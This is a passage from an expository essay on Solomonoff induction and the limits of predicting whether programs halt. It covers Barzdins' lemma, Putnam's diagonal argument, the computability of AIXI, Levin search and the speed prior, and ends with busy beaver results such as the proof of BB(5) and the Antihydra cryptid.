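3. The shortened number takes only about n − j bits to describe, so a program only slightly longer than that can run for the same length of time and then halt.
4. If j is a large enough constant, that program has at most n − 1 bits, so the time is no longer than T(n − 1).

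The rule therefore makes fewer than 2^j mistakes at each program length, however many programs have that length. If j were 5, it would make fewer than 640 mistakes in the first 20 lengths, which contain about a million questions, and fewer than 1,280 in the first 40, which contain about a trillion.

The theorem also shows that knowing one 20-bit program, the slowest that halts, is enough to settle almost all the halting questions about programs of up to 40 bits. There are about 2.2 trillion such programs, and only about a million of them, up to a constant factor, halt after more than T(20) steps.

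So most of the agent's success on this list comes from the feedback and unlimited computing time. A person with both could follow the same rule and be right almost every time, without any insight into why particular programs halt. But nobody could provide the feedback without an oracle. The useful answers are about programs that run longer than any we have seen halt, and we would have to be told before the next question that they do halt.

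### What the prior adds

The universal prior still gives the agent two advantages over this rule.

The first is a lower log loss. The rule gives yes/no answers, and anyone who turns these into probabilities has to allow for mistakes. Suppose she answers "never" a million times and is wrong 20 times. If she gives "halts" a probability of one in 50,000 each time, she loses 15.6 bits on each mistake and about 29 bits on the other answers combined, or about 341 bits in total. As the list grows, this loss increases roughly with the square of the program length, while the exact agent's loss increases only in proportion to the length. In the toy example, the agent avoids the extra loss from this caution because predictors that wait for too many programs never print anything.

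The agent's second advantage is that it doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Suppose someone with an oracle asks about halting programs from fastest to slowest, mixed with programs that never halt. Each halting program then runs longer than the ones before it, so the rule gets them all wrong. But the number m is enough to answer every question about programs of up to n bits, in any order. If the questions are on a separate tape, the agent's total loss is still at most about n bits plus the smaller terms.

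### Answering without feedback

Without feedback, no program can do nearly as well. Bienvenu and colleagues consider algorithms that predict whether a given program halts, and count a missing answer as an error. In an optimal language, every such algorithm errs on at least a fixed positive share of the programs of up to n bits, for all sufficiently large n, though the share depends on the algorithm.

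To see why, suppose an algorithm errs on at most one program in 2^d. We can wait until it has answered all but that share of the questions, then count its "halts" answers. The count differs from the true number of halting programs by at most about 2^(n−d), so we can correct it with about n − d bits, plus a few bits to describe d. If d were large, we could therefore describe the true number in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible.

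The other results in the paper fill in the picture:

- **A common limit.** There is one positive error rate that every algorithm reaches or comes arbitrarily close to at infinitely many lengths.
- **Good lengths.** For any positive error rate, however small, some algorithm gets down to about that rate at infinitely many lengths.
- **Random choices.** Both limits still apply to algorithms that toss coins, if we average their errors over the coin tosses.

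In an optimal language, the proportion of programs that halt doesn't approach a limit as the programs get longer. Any computable series of estimates of this proportion is eventually always wrong by more than some fixed amount, so we can't learn the proportion and use it as a forecast.

A mathematician who answers only when she has a proof faces a similar limit. If she works from a fixed list of sound axioms, a program can search for the same proofs, so she corresponds to an algorithm that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. Whether such an algorithm can leave only a very small share of questions unanswered depends on the programming language. If a program can translate any other language into this one, adding at most a constant number of bits, then every algorithm that makes no mistakes leaves at least a fixed share of questions unanswered at all sufficiently large lengths.

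These results are about optimal languages, and halting is much easier to judge in some other languages. Bienvenu and colleagues cite a proof that for Turing machines whose tape ends on one side, an algorithm can correctly judge halting for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows, because most of these machines quickly run off the end of the tape. The same question for tapes with no end on either side was still open when they wrote. A high score on randomly chosen programs can therefore depend more on the language the programs are written in than on how well anyone understands them.

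### The answers contained in the agent's first forecast

The exact agent might also learn about halting from its own probabilities, since anyone who knew the exact value of M for a single bit could work out the answer to every halting question.

To find out whether a program p halts, we write another program, q, that runs p and prints a 1 only if p halts. If q has 10 bits and p halts, q contributes 1/1,024 to M(1). As with the bits of Ω, we run all programs side by side, this time adding up the weights of the minimal programs that have printed a 1. Suppose that M(1) is exactly 0.4 and the total has reached 0.3995. If q hasn't printed a 1 yet, p never halts, because adding q's 1/1,024 would take the total above 0.4.

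No program can use this method, because programs can only approximate M from below, as Hutter (2003) explains in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*.

Before any data arrive, M(1), without rescaling, is the probability that the exact agent gives to the first bit being a 1. Written out in full, this first forecast therefore contains the answer to every halting question. It doesn't follow that the agent knows these answers and will use them when someone asks.

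The agent doesn't carry out the calculation above, because it only conditions on its data, and no program in the mixture can look up M(1). This provably makes a difference when predicting the bits of Ω. Someone with the exact value of M(1) could compute as many of them as she liked, while the agent has a log loss of about one bit on each.

Computing the exact agent's probabilities requires the power of a halting oracle, but its forecasts are only as good as a mixture of programs can make them. An agent that inspected its own probabilities and reasoned about them would be a different predictor, equivalent to a program with a halting oracle. It could predict both Ω and the halting list perfectly.

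### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Halting answers may also be mixed with other data, only some of which follow a pattern. Mixing causes no difficulty if a program can compute the probabilities for the whole sequence. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives the example of a sequence that alternates between digits of π and random digits. M's probability for the correct digit of π approaches 1, and its probability for each possible random digit approaches 1/10.

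Scott Garrabrant asks about two harder cases in *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*. The first is whether M's probability of heads approaches the true chance when a coin's chance of heads is an uncomputable number.

For almost every bias, M's forecasts approach the true bias with probability 1. Suppose we choose the bias uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then toss the coin repeatedly. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of another head is given by the earlier rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is computable. By Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which Hutter and Muchnik state for every universal prior, M's forecasts approach this rule's forecasts with probability 1. The rule's forecasts in turn approach the true bias. So we have zero probability of choosing a bias for which M has a positive chance of failing, if any exist. However, we can't conclude from this that M succeeds for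 any particular uncomputable bias, such as Ω.

A weaker result covers every bias. Let K be the length of the rule's description, including constants. Over n tosses, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's forecasts and the true chance is at most

½ ln(n + 1) + 0.35K.

With K at 100 and a million tosses, this comes to about 42. A forecast that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum, so we should expect at most about 4,200 of the million forecasts to be off by that much. The share of poor forecasts shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue.

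### An adversary between the coin tosses

In Garrabrant's second case, every other bit comes from a fair coin, and an adversary who can use uncomputable methods chooses the rest. The adversary sees all the earlier bits but no later ones. Does M's probability for each coin toss approach 1/2?

If the adversary writes the halting answers in order, Barzdins' lemma gives a partial answer. A program that contains k and m can supply the first 2^k halting answers and give each coin toss a probability of 1/2. With a million tosses and the earlier allowance of 300 bits for the instructions, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 0.35 × 329, or 114. At most about 11,400 of the million coin forecasts (just over 1%) should be off by 0.1 or more. Nearly all late forecasts must therefore be close to 1/2, though this doesn't prove that every one is.

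There is no such bound for an adversary whose bits have no short description. For any single computable forecaster, we can write a corrected version that copies it on the adversary's bits and assigns probability 1/2 on the coin tosses. The corrected version does at least as well on average, so its weight in M grows relative to the original's. But the adversary is playing against the whole mixture and can favour different programs at different times. Correcting M in the same way would require its exact forecasts, which no program can compute, so the mixture need not contain the corrected version.

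This is one case of the question that Lattimore and colleagues left open, about rules that fix only the probabilities of some bits.

### Halting questions that follow a computable rule

The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues covers rules that fix the selected bits exactly. For example, suppose someone chooses programs by an uncomputable method and asks whether each one halts. One rule is to run each program for a million steps, predict "halts" if it has stopped, and make no prediction otherwise. This rule is computable, and its predictions are always right. If it makes infinitely many predictions, the rescaled M will eventually give nearly 100% probability to "halts" in those cases, however unpredictable the other bits are.

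The proof uses the fact that we can detect when a sequence breaks a computable rule. Suppose a program prints all the bits so far and then one that contradicts the rule. We can stop the program at that point, so its output has a description that marks its own end. The total weight of all such descriptions of a string is about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest one. M also includes programs that continue past the string, and in the long run these outweigh the ones that stop by any factor we choose. The share of M's weight on the wrong bit therefore shrinks to zero.

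The long-run claim comes from an unpublished theorem that Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find a public version of its proof. Their own results imply the same convergence by a different method, a game in which one player distributes probability over a tree of strings while another tries to make the errors large.

They also show that the sum of the squared errors on the selected bits is finite. For a general pattern described by a program of k bits, their bound on this sum grows about as fast as k⁴ × 4^k. If the pattern is a rule that classifies every question within a fixed computable time limit, the bound grows only about as fast as k³ × (log k)⁴. For a 100-bit program, ignoring constant factors, the first bound is about 10^68 and the second is about 2 billion. The second bound applies to the question of whether a program stops within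 a million steps.

The rule only has to work on the sequence that occurs, not on every possible sequence. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of predicting the first bit printed by each program on a list, where every program prints at least one bit. Running a program on the list always reveals its first bit, though this method would take forever on a program that prints nothing. M still learns to predict the first bits of the programs on the list.

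The theorem doesn't cover the most natural rule for predicting halting, which is to run each program with no time limit and predict "halts" if it stops. If a program runs forever, so does the rule, and it never outputs anything, not even "no prediction". Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules of this kind but leave the question open.

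## What is left when the agent must be computable

The exact agent's record on halting questions depends on the true values of M, which no computer can calculate. Any agent that anyone could build would be a program that produces each forecast in finitely many steps. Such a program can still have a guarantee against a limited set of rivals, but not against every computable human.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

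In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of learning from experience. Putnam wanted such a logic to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be something a program could carry out, but he proved that no method meets both conditions.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Given any computable predictor, a program can compute its forecast of the first bit, output a bit to which the forecast gave a probability of at most 1/2, feed that bit to the predictor, and repeat the procedure for the next one. The resulting sequence is therefore computable. The predictor has a log loss of at least one bit in every round, while the program that prints the sequence could predict it with no loss.

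For example, one rule gives the next bit a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after h 1s in n bits. We write a 0 if this probability is at least 1/2, and a 1 otherwise. The rule's forecasts begin 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, so the sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and it alternates forever. After 1,000 rounds the rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 it would have lost by always forecasting 1/2, on a sequence that most people would predict correctly after the first few bits. A better rule would predict the alternation, but it would have its own diagonal sequence.

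The adversary in Dai's guessing game used the same trick against the exact agent, but needed uncomputable powers to work out what the agent would say. An ordinary program can work this out for a computable agent. A person who knew the agent's program could, with enough time, run it before each round and predict the opposite. So every computable agent falls behind some computable rival without limit.

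The argument also applies to a computable human, since a program that simulated her could print a sequence she would never learn to predict. It therefore doesn't show that people are better than computable agents.

### How Solomonoff and Levin tried to avoid it

The obvious universal agent is a mixture of all computable predictors. To compute the mixture, we would need a program that lists exactly the predictors that always answer. No such program exists. The reason is easiest to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return a number, and no others, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always returns a number, but it differs from each fₙ at n, so it is missing from the list.

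Solomonoff and Levin include programs that may never produce an answer. If the computation of fₙ(n) runs forever, so does the computation of g(n), and there is no contradiction. A program can easily list all programs if it doesn't have to check which ones work. M therefore includes programs that stop printing, such as 0111 in the toy table, and these programs cause the gap in its probabilities.

A program can approximate the universal prior M from below, and M dominates every distribution that can be approximated this way, including those whose probabilities, like M's, sum to less than one. M therefore belongs to the class it dominates. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) shows that some other classes have no such member. No distribution that a program can compute to any desired accuracy dominates all the others of that kind, and no limit-computable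 distribution dominates all the limit-computable ones.

Sterkenburg judges that the attempt fails, because a program can approximate M(x) from below but not the agent's predictions. He proves this as follows:

1. Suppose that a program could approximate the predictions from below. Start a sequence with a run of 1s. Since an endless run of 1s is computable, the agent's probability for another 1 eventually exceeds 1/2, and the program eventually detects a point in the run where it does.
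2. End the run at that point with a 0, then start another run of 1s and do the same again.
3. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, each of which the agent considered less likely than not.
4. But the agent's forecasts approach certainty on every computable sequence, so this is a contradiction.

The predictions are still limit-computable, so we could accept all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and look for the best one. But Putnam's argument then applies again, this time with a halting oracle for the program that writes the sequence. The same happens at every higher level.

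Sterkenburg also asks how anyone would use a limit-computable method. At some point the user has to stop waiting and act on the current estimate. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, it is misleading to say the method is within reach of computation.

Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. A defender could call M the best available compromise between Putnam's two conditions, but he answers that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts. This is a strong objection to treating the exact agent as a method. The dominance bound still holds for the exact agent, but nobody could ever consult that agent about a conjecture.

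### How far the agent is from being computable

Some uncomputable quantities are harder to obtain than others. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much computing power each version of M needs. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does the same for AIXI, a universal agent that also acts. AIXI uses a mixture like M to predict how its surroundings will respond to each action, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The table gives their results for an agent that values rewards over an unlimited future.

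| Quantity | Computing power that is enough |
|---|---|
| M(x), the probability of a string | approximation from below |
| Predictions from M | limit-computable |
| Rescaled M and its predictions | limit-computable |
| Predictions from M without the programs that stop printing | limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| AIXI's best action, original definition | limit-computable with an oracle for the halting problem of programs that have a halting oracle |
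| A nearly best action, original definition | limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| AIXI's best action, revised definition | limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| A nearly best action, revised definition | limit-computable |

To remove programs such as 0111 from the mixture, we would have to know which programs print forever, and deciding that is harder than the halting problem. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which the resulting distribution is not even limit-computable.

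AIXI is harder to compute than M's predictions for two reasons. First, its original definition assumes that the interaction continues forever, which raises the same difficulty about programs that stop. The revised definition avoids this. Second, two actions may have exactly the same value. If both are worth 0.5, their estimates may keep switching order as they approach 0.5, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best removes this problem.

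Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless unless it is at least limit-computable, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets the same minimum for a "perfect agent". M's predictions meet this standard, but the standard doesn't limit how long estimates may stay wrong. If a program halts after 10^100 steps, an estimate based on running programs could stay wrong for longer than any computer could last.

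### The agent as an ideal to approach

Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can reach the standard. Philosophers similarly study perfectly rational belief, although no person's beliefs are perfectly rational. An agent that approximates M can use better estimates as computers improve.

The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this defence conflicts with the earlier reply about the choice of universal machine. That reply was that exact agents based on different machines almost surely come to agree, which requires them to give zero probability to exactly the same events. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives zero probability to its own diagonal sequence, and two computable priors may have different diagonal sequences.

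Suppose one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Its diagonal sequence can be an endless string of 0s. Another prior gives half its weight to that string and half to coin tosses. After twenty 0s, the second prior assigns a probability of more than 99.999% to all the remaining bits being 0. The first still assigns this a probability of zero and always will, so the same evidence moves the two priors towards complete disagreement.

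If we accepted only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. The universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions, so its defenders must give up either guaranteed agreement or computability.

Neth considers the reply that the exact values of M are the agent's real beliefs and the approximations are just tools for reporting them. He doubts that a physical agent could have uncomputable beliefs, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior. The reply would make little difference in a contest on halting questions, because the judges can score only the forecasts the agent reports.

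Sterkenburg also doubts that the universal prior can serve as a gold standard, because for any computable method we can design a universal machine and a step limit that make the method count as an approximation to M. The goal of approximating the universal prior therefore gives no reason to prefer one computable method over another. Supporters can argue for a particular machine, but they would need reasons from outside the theory, under which all universal machines are equally acceptable.

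He applies this to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numbers. Some researchers hope that Solomonoff's theory will explain why these networks learn so well. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues found that networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a common compression method. He finds the result interesting but sees little use in calling this tendency an approximation to the universal prior. A network is computable, so it must do badly on some computable patterns, and he thinks it is more useful to ask which ones.

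### Strong predictors must be long

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a short program could at least learn all the simple sequences. His predictors name the next bit without giving a probability, and have unlimited time and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. (Allowing it to guess at random doesn't help much, since a program can estimate the probabilities of its guesses and write the less likely bit.)

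If a computable predictor learns every sequence that some program of up to n bits can print, the predictor must be at least n bits long, minus a constant. The proof uses the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor never learns this sequence, so no program of up to n bits prints it. A program made of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses does print it, so that program must be longer than n bits, and the instructions add only a constant to its length. Some short predictors can still learn very complicated sequences. For example, "always predict 0" learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever.

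A predictor only slightly longer than this is enough. It contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After k bits of data, it runs all the programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit from the first of those h that agrees with the data. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever can print k + 1 bits. For n = 100, this predictor needs about 115 bits plus a constant. The number h plays the same role as the number of halting programs in Barzdins' lemma, and no program can compute h for every n.

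Legg also shows that beyond some level of strength, nobody can prove that a predictor is strong. Suppose we have a list of axioms that proves nothing false. We can write a program that searches the proofs for a statement of the form "this predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits" and prints the first such predictor it finds. This program is itself a description of the predictor, and its length is a constant plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write n. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 20 bits plus the constant. But a predictor that strong can't have a description much shorter than a million bits. If n is large enough, this is a contradiction, so the search never finds a proof. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

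Both results also apply to people, if people are computable. If describing a mathematician's judgement takes 10^15 bits, she is complicated enough to be a very strong predictor, but that doesn't guarantee that she is one. If she is, nobody could prove it from axioms of this kind.

The sequences that require a long predictor are also extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, finds the first one that agrees with the data, and predicts the next bit it prints. We can replace 2ⁿ with any faster-growing computable function. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is enough for the earlier twin-prime questions, where the nth answer takes roughly 10ⁿ steps.

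So an agent can learn those answers without uncomputable powers, but doing so still takes an enormous amount of computation. Even with the original limit of 2ⁿ, the predictor needs about 2^(2n+2) steps after n bits. At a billion steps a second, this takes about 73 minutes after 20 bits and about 146 years after 30.

### Time limits that the axioms can justify

A faster-growing time limit lets a predictor learn more sequences, but no computable limit grows fastest. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, design a predictor that keeps raising its limit as it proves theorems. Before using a function as a time limit, the predictor must prove that the function is total, meaning that it returns a value for every input. Otherwise, computing the limit might never finish.

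After the nth bit, the predictor does the following:

1. It derives one more theorem from its axioms.
2. It takes all the functions that it has proved total so far and uses their largest value at n as the time limit.
3. It runs each program of up to n bits until the program has printed n bits or reached the limit.
4. It permanently discards programs that printed a wrong bit, and suspends those that ran out of time.
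5. It predicts with the remaining programs, weighted by length as in M. Each time a suspended program returns, its weight halves.

Their theorem states that the predictor learns a sequence if some program for that sequence has a running time bounded by a function that the axioms prove is total. After some point, such a program is never suspended again, so its weight stops falling. Programs that make a mistake are eliminated, and programs that keep running out of time either stay suspended or lose half their weight each time they return. The correct programs therefore end up with almost all the weight.

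What this predictor can learn thus depends on its axioms. The functions that the weak system RCA₀ can prove total are exactly the primitive recursive ones, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The Ackermann function grows faster than all of these, but Peano arithmetic can prove it total. Goodstein's function is also total, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it. Zimmermann and Cremers conclude that stronger axioms make a stronger learner. They also say that a predictor based on RCA₀ can't learn a sequence whose bits take as long to compute as the Ackermann function, but their theorem covers only what a predictor can learn, not what it can't.

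This gives a mathematician who trusts stronger axioms a possible advantage over a predictor with weaker ones, as Lucas might have hoped. But she would benefit only by carrying out the longer computations, and these are too long for any physical contest to reveal the difference. In a common version of the Ackermann function, the value for inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits.

Zimmermann and Cremers then consider a world that produces bits at a steady pace, so that computing the first n bits takes at most a fixed multiple of n steps. A time limit of n² is then eventually long enough, and even RCA₀ proves that n² is total, so their predictor learns every such sequence. They add that inserting clock signals would make any computable sequence fit this description, for instance with 00 for each tick and 10 or 11 for the actual bits. The sequence then also shows how much time has passed.

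This matters for any real test on hard but decidable questions. If a computer takes a week to find each answer, feedback arrives only as fast as that computer produces it, so the agent doesn't need to allow for computations that might run longer than any provable limit. But it may have to run a very large number of programs for a week each, instead of one. The argument doesn't cover answers from a halting oracle, since no program produces those answers at any speed.

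### The price of searching all programs

Several well-known designs limit time directly. In 1973 Levin described a method, now called Levin search, for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each program of L bits 2^(−L) of the total time. These shares add up to at most 1 if programs mark their own end. The method checks whether each output is a solution. If some program of L bits would find and verify a solution in t steps, Levin search finds one within about 2^L × t steps.

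Suppose the best program takes a million steps, which is a thousandth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the best program | Factor | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about a million | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | about a trillion | 35 years |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | 37 million years |

In the twin-prime example, not knowing the 300-bit program adds at most 300 bits to the exact agent's log loss. An agent that has to search for the program multiplies its running time by 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. A mathematician who understands the question doesn't need to search, so she has a huge advantage over that agent on this task.

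Levin search can also look for a proof that a program never halts, because a computer can easily check a proof. If no proof exists, the search never ends. Hutter later designed an algorithm that avoids the factor of 2^L by searching for proofs that a program is both correct and fast. Zimmermann and Cremers describe it as the fastest possible algorithm for every well-defined problem, apart from a factor of 5 and some additive terms. Those terms include the time needed to find the proof, which can be so long that the algorithm is useless in practice.

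Unlike Levin search, which finds solutions but doesn't give probabilities, Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, assigns probabilities to strings. It works in phases. Phase i runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of L bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps. If that program prints the observed string x during phase i, it adds 2^(−i) × 2^(−L) to the probability of x. Slow programs first print x in later phases, so they add less.

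The later phases add so little that a program can approximate the speed prior as closely as desired. The phases after phase i add at most 2^(−i) in total, and the phases up to i take about 2^(i+1) steps. Suppose x has a probability of 2^(−40) and we want an error of at most a thousandth of that. We need about 50 phases, or 2^51 steps, which takes 26 days at a billion steps a second. If another observation halves the probability of x, the same relative accuracy takes twice as long.

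The speed prior also has a weaker guarantee. If a program of L bits prints x in t steps, the total log loss on x is at most 2L + log₂ t bits. This is a good bound for a fast program, since even a trillion steps add only 40 bits. But a program that tests every number in turn needs at least 10ⁿ steps for the first n twin-prime answers, which adds about 3.3 bits per answer. Giving each answer probability 1/2 loses only 1 bit per answer, so the bound doesn't show that the agent can do better than guessing.

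AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on both time and program length. It considers programs of up to L bits that take at most t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before starting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and accepts only programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each round, it runs the accepted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by estimated reward, AIXItl does at least as well as any accepted program within the limits. Each round takes about 2^L × t steps, and the initial search grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. However, a mathematician's intuition might be reliable even if no one can prove it, and AIXItl would then exclude a program that copied it.

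### A guarantee against a fixed pool of methods

The dominance bound also holds for a finite mixture that a computer can run. Suppose we choose N methods of judging mathematical questions and give each a time limit per question. If a method doesn't give a forecast in time, we count its forecast as 50%. We start with equal weights and update them after each answer, as in the exact agent's panel. On every sequence of answers, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ N bits.

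With 1,024 methods and a limit of one minute each, the difference is at most 10 bits. Running the methods one after another takes about 17 hours per question. A pool of every program up to 20 bits long has about 2.1 million members. The difference is then at most 21 bits, but each question takes four years. Doubling the pool weakens the guarantee by one bit and doubles the running time.

This guarantee also covers halting questions. If one of the 1,024 methods forecasts as well as a particular mathematician, the agent can never fall more than 10 bits behind her. The method can be a very long program, because the 10-bit limit depends on the number of methods, not their length. But someone has to choose the methods, and if the agent does well because experts chose good ones, they deserve part of the credit. A logical inductor has a similar guarantee, which also covers only forecasting methods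 with limited computing time, but here we know the number of bits in advance.

If a computable human uses a method outside the agent's pool, the human's lead over the agent can grow without limit. This can happen on the agent's diagonal sequence, which a program can predict by running the agent and reversing its forecasts. That program is not in the pool because running the agent requires running every method in the pool, which takes longer than any one method is allowed.

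Unlike the exact agent, the bounded agent also doesn't know which programs will never print anything more. If the agent and a mathematician have the same computer and a minute per question, they see the same programs stop, and both have to use other evidence to judge the programs that are still running.

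## How well people judge halting questions

When a program is still running and the time is up, people have to judge it on other evidence. The best record of how well they do this comes from the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. To find BB(n), the longest run of any n-state Turing machine that halts, people have to settle the halting question for every machine of that size. (The machines use two tape symbols and start on a blank tape.)

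The Busy Beaver values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, the running time of a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the year before. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this value was correct, because nobody had found a longer-running machine in 30 years. An online collaboration proved the conjecture in 2024. On this problem, people were better at guessing the answer than at predicting what they would be able to prove.

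### Settling every five-state machine

There are about 16.7 trillion rule tables for five-state machines, but most of the differences between them don't matter. The proof starts with an empty table and adds a rule only when the machine needs one, so it never compares tables that differ only in rules the machine doesn't use. It also skips most tables that are relabelled or mirror-image copies of others. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt. Blanchard and colleagues list the methods that settled them:

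| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short runs that end in a halt or a repeating loop | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Other kinds of closed set | 6,617 |
| Runs of up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

A configuration consists of the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. A closed set is a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration and no halting ones, and every step from a configuration in the set leads to another in the set. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The set can also include configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe than the machine's actual behaviour.

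None of the general methods worked on thirteen of the machines. One of these enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, far more than any computer could run one by one. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Coq generates the machines, runs the decision methods and checks that they are valid, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Hundreds of people took part in the discussions, and most contributors had no academic post.

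### The six-state machines

The largest known running time for six states is already too large to write out. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the same collaboration, gives the current lower bound, which can be described using three towers of powers, each of the form 10 to the power of 10 and so on. The first tower has slightly more than eight 10s, the second has as many 10s as the value of the first, and the third has as many 10s as the value of the second. The record machine, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more steps than the value of the third tower.

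On 30 October 2026, 1,303 of about 33 billion six-state Turing machines remained unresolved, or 608 counting equivalent machines once. BusyBeaverWiki had recorded 1,458,704 unresolved machines in May 2023. AI systems helped with a substantial share of the last thousand or so machines resolved, so the recent progress doesn't measure human ability alone.

*Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* argued in 2013 that some machines would likely remain unresolved, because people trying to settle more of them would run into problems that current mathematics can't solve. The collaboration calls a machine a cryptid if deciding whether it halts seems to require solving such a problem. It has found no cryptids with five states, but at least a dozen with six.

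Larger machines can encode questions that the axioms of set theory can't settle. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described the first explicit example in 2016, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known example now has 215 states and dates from October 2026. It searches the proofs of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZFC can't prove this. (The axiom of choice makes no difference to which machines we can prove never halt.)

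ZFC therefore can't determine BB(215) either. If it could, we could in principle run the machine for BB(215) steps, see that it was still going, and so prove that set theory is consistent. The smallest n for which ZFC can't determine BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20.

People who trust the axioms of set theory therefore expect the 215-state machine to run forever, but they expect the same of the best-known six-state cryptid for statistical reasons.

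### Antihydra as a random walk

In June 2024 mxdys reported the erratic behaviour of this cryptid, now called Antihydra, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found the simple rule behind it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a version that anyone can carry out by hand:

1. Start with the number 8 and a score of 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the score. If it is odd, subtract 1.
3. Halt if the score is −1. Otherwise, multiply the number by 3/2, round down and return to step 2.

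Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in which we halve even numbers, and triple odd numbers and add 1.

Nobody has found a pattern in the order of the odd and even numbers. If we treat each number as equally likely to be odd or even, the score becomes a random walk that goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. Let q be the chance that the walk ever falls to one point below its current position. Half the time, it does so on the next step. Otherwise it goes up by 2 and has to fall by one point three times. It can't skip a level on the way down, so the chance of this is q³. Therefore

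q = ½ + ½q³,

which we can rearrange as (q − 1)(q² + q − 1) = 0. One solution is q = 1, which would mean that the walk is certain to fall below any level. But the walk rises by half a point per step on average, so it has a positive chance of never falling below its starting point. The only other positive solution is

q = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

To halt from a score of n, the walk must fall by one point n + 1 times, so the chance of halting is q^(n+1).

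| Number | Score after this number | Chance of ever halting in the random model |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 61.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 23.6% |
| 12 | 4 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 6 | 3.4% |
| 27 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 40 | 7 | 2.1% |
| 60 | 9 | 0.8% |
| 90 | 11 | 0.3% |

Before running the rule, a person who trusted this model would think Antihydra probably halts. After seeing only seven numbers, she would be 99.7% sure that it doesn't.

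People have now applied the rule 2^38 (about 275 billion) times, producing a number with about 48 billion digits. The Turing machine itself would have needed a number of steps that is almost 97 billion digits long, so the simulation is possible only because people understand what the machine does. The random model predicts a score of about 2^37 (137 billion) at this point, and BusyBeaverWiki reports a score above 2^37. Given that score, the chance of halting under the model is below 10^(−28,723,042,565).

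### Why the calculation is not a proof

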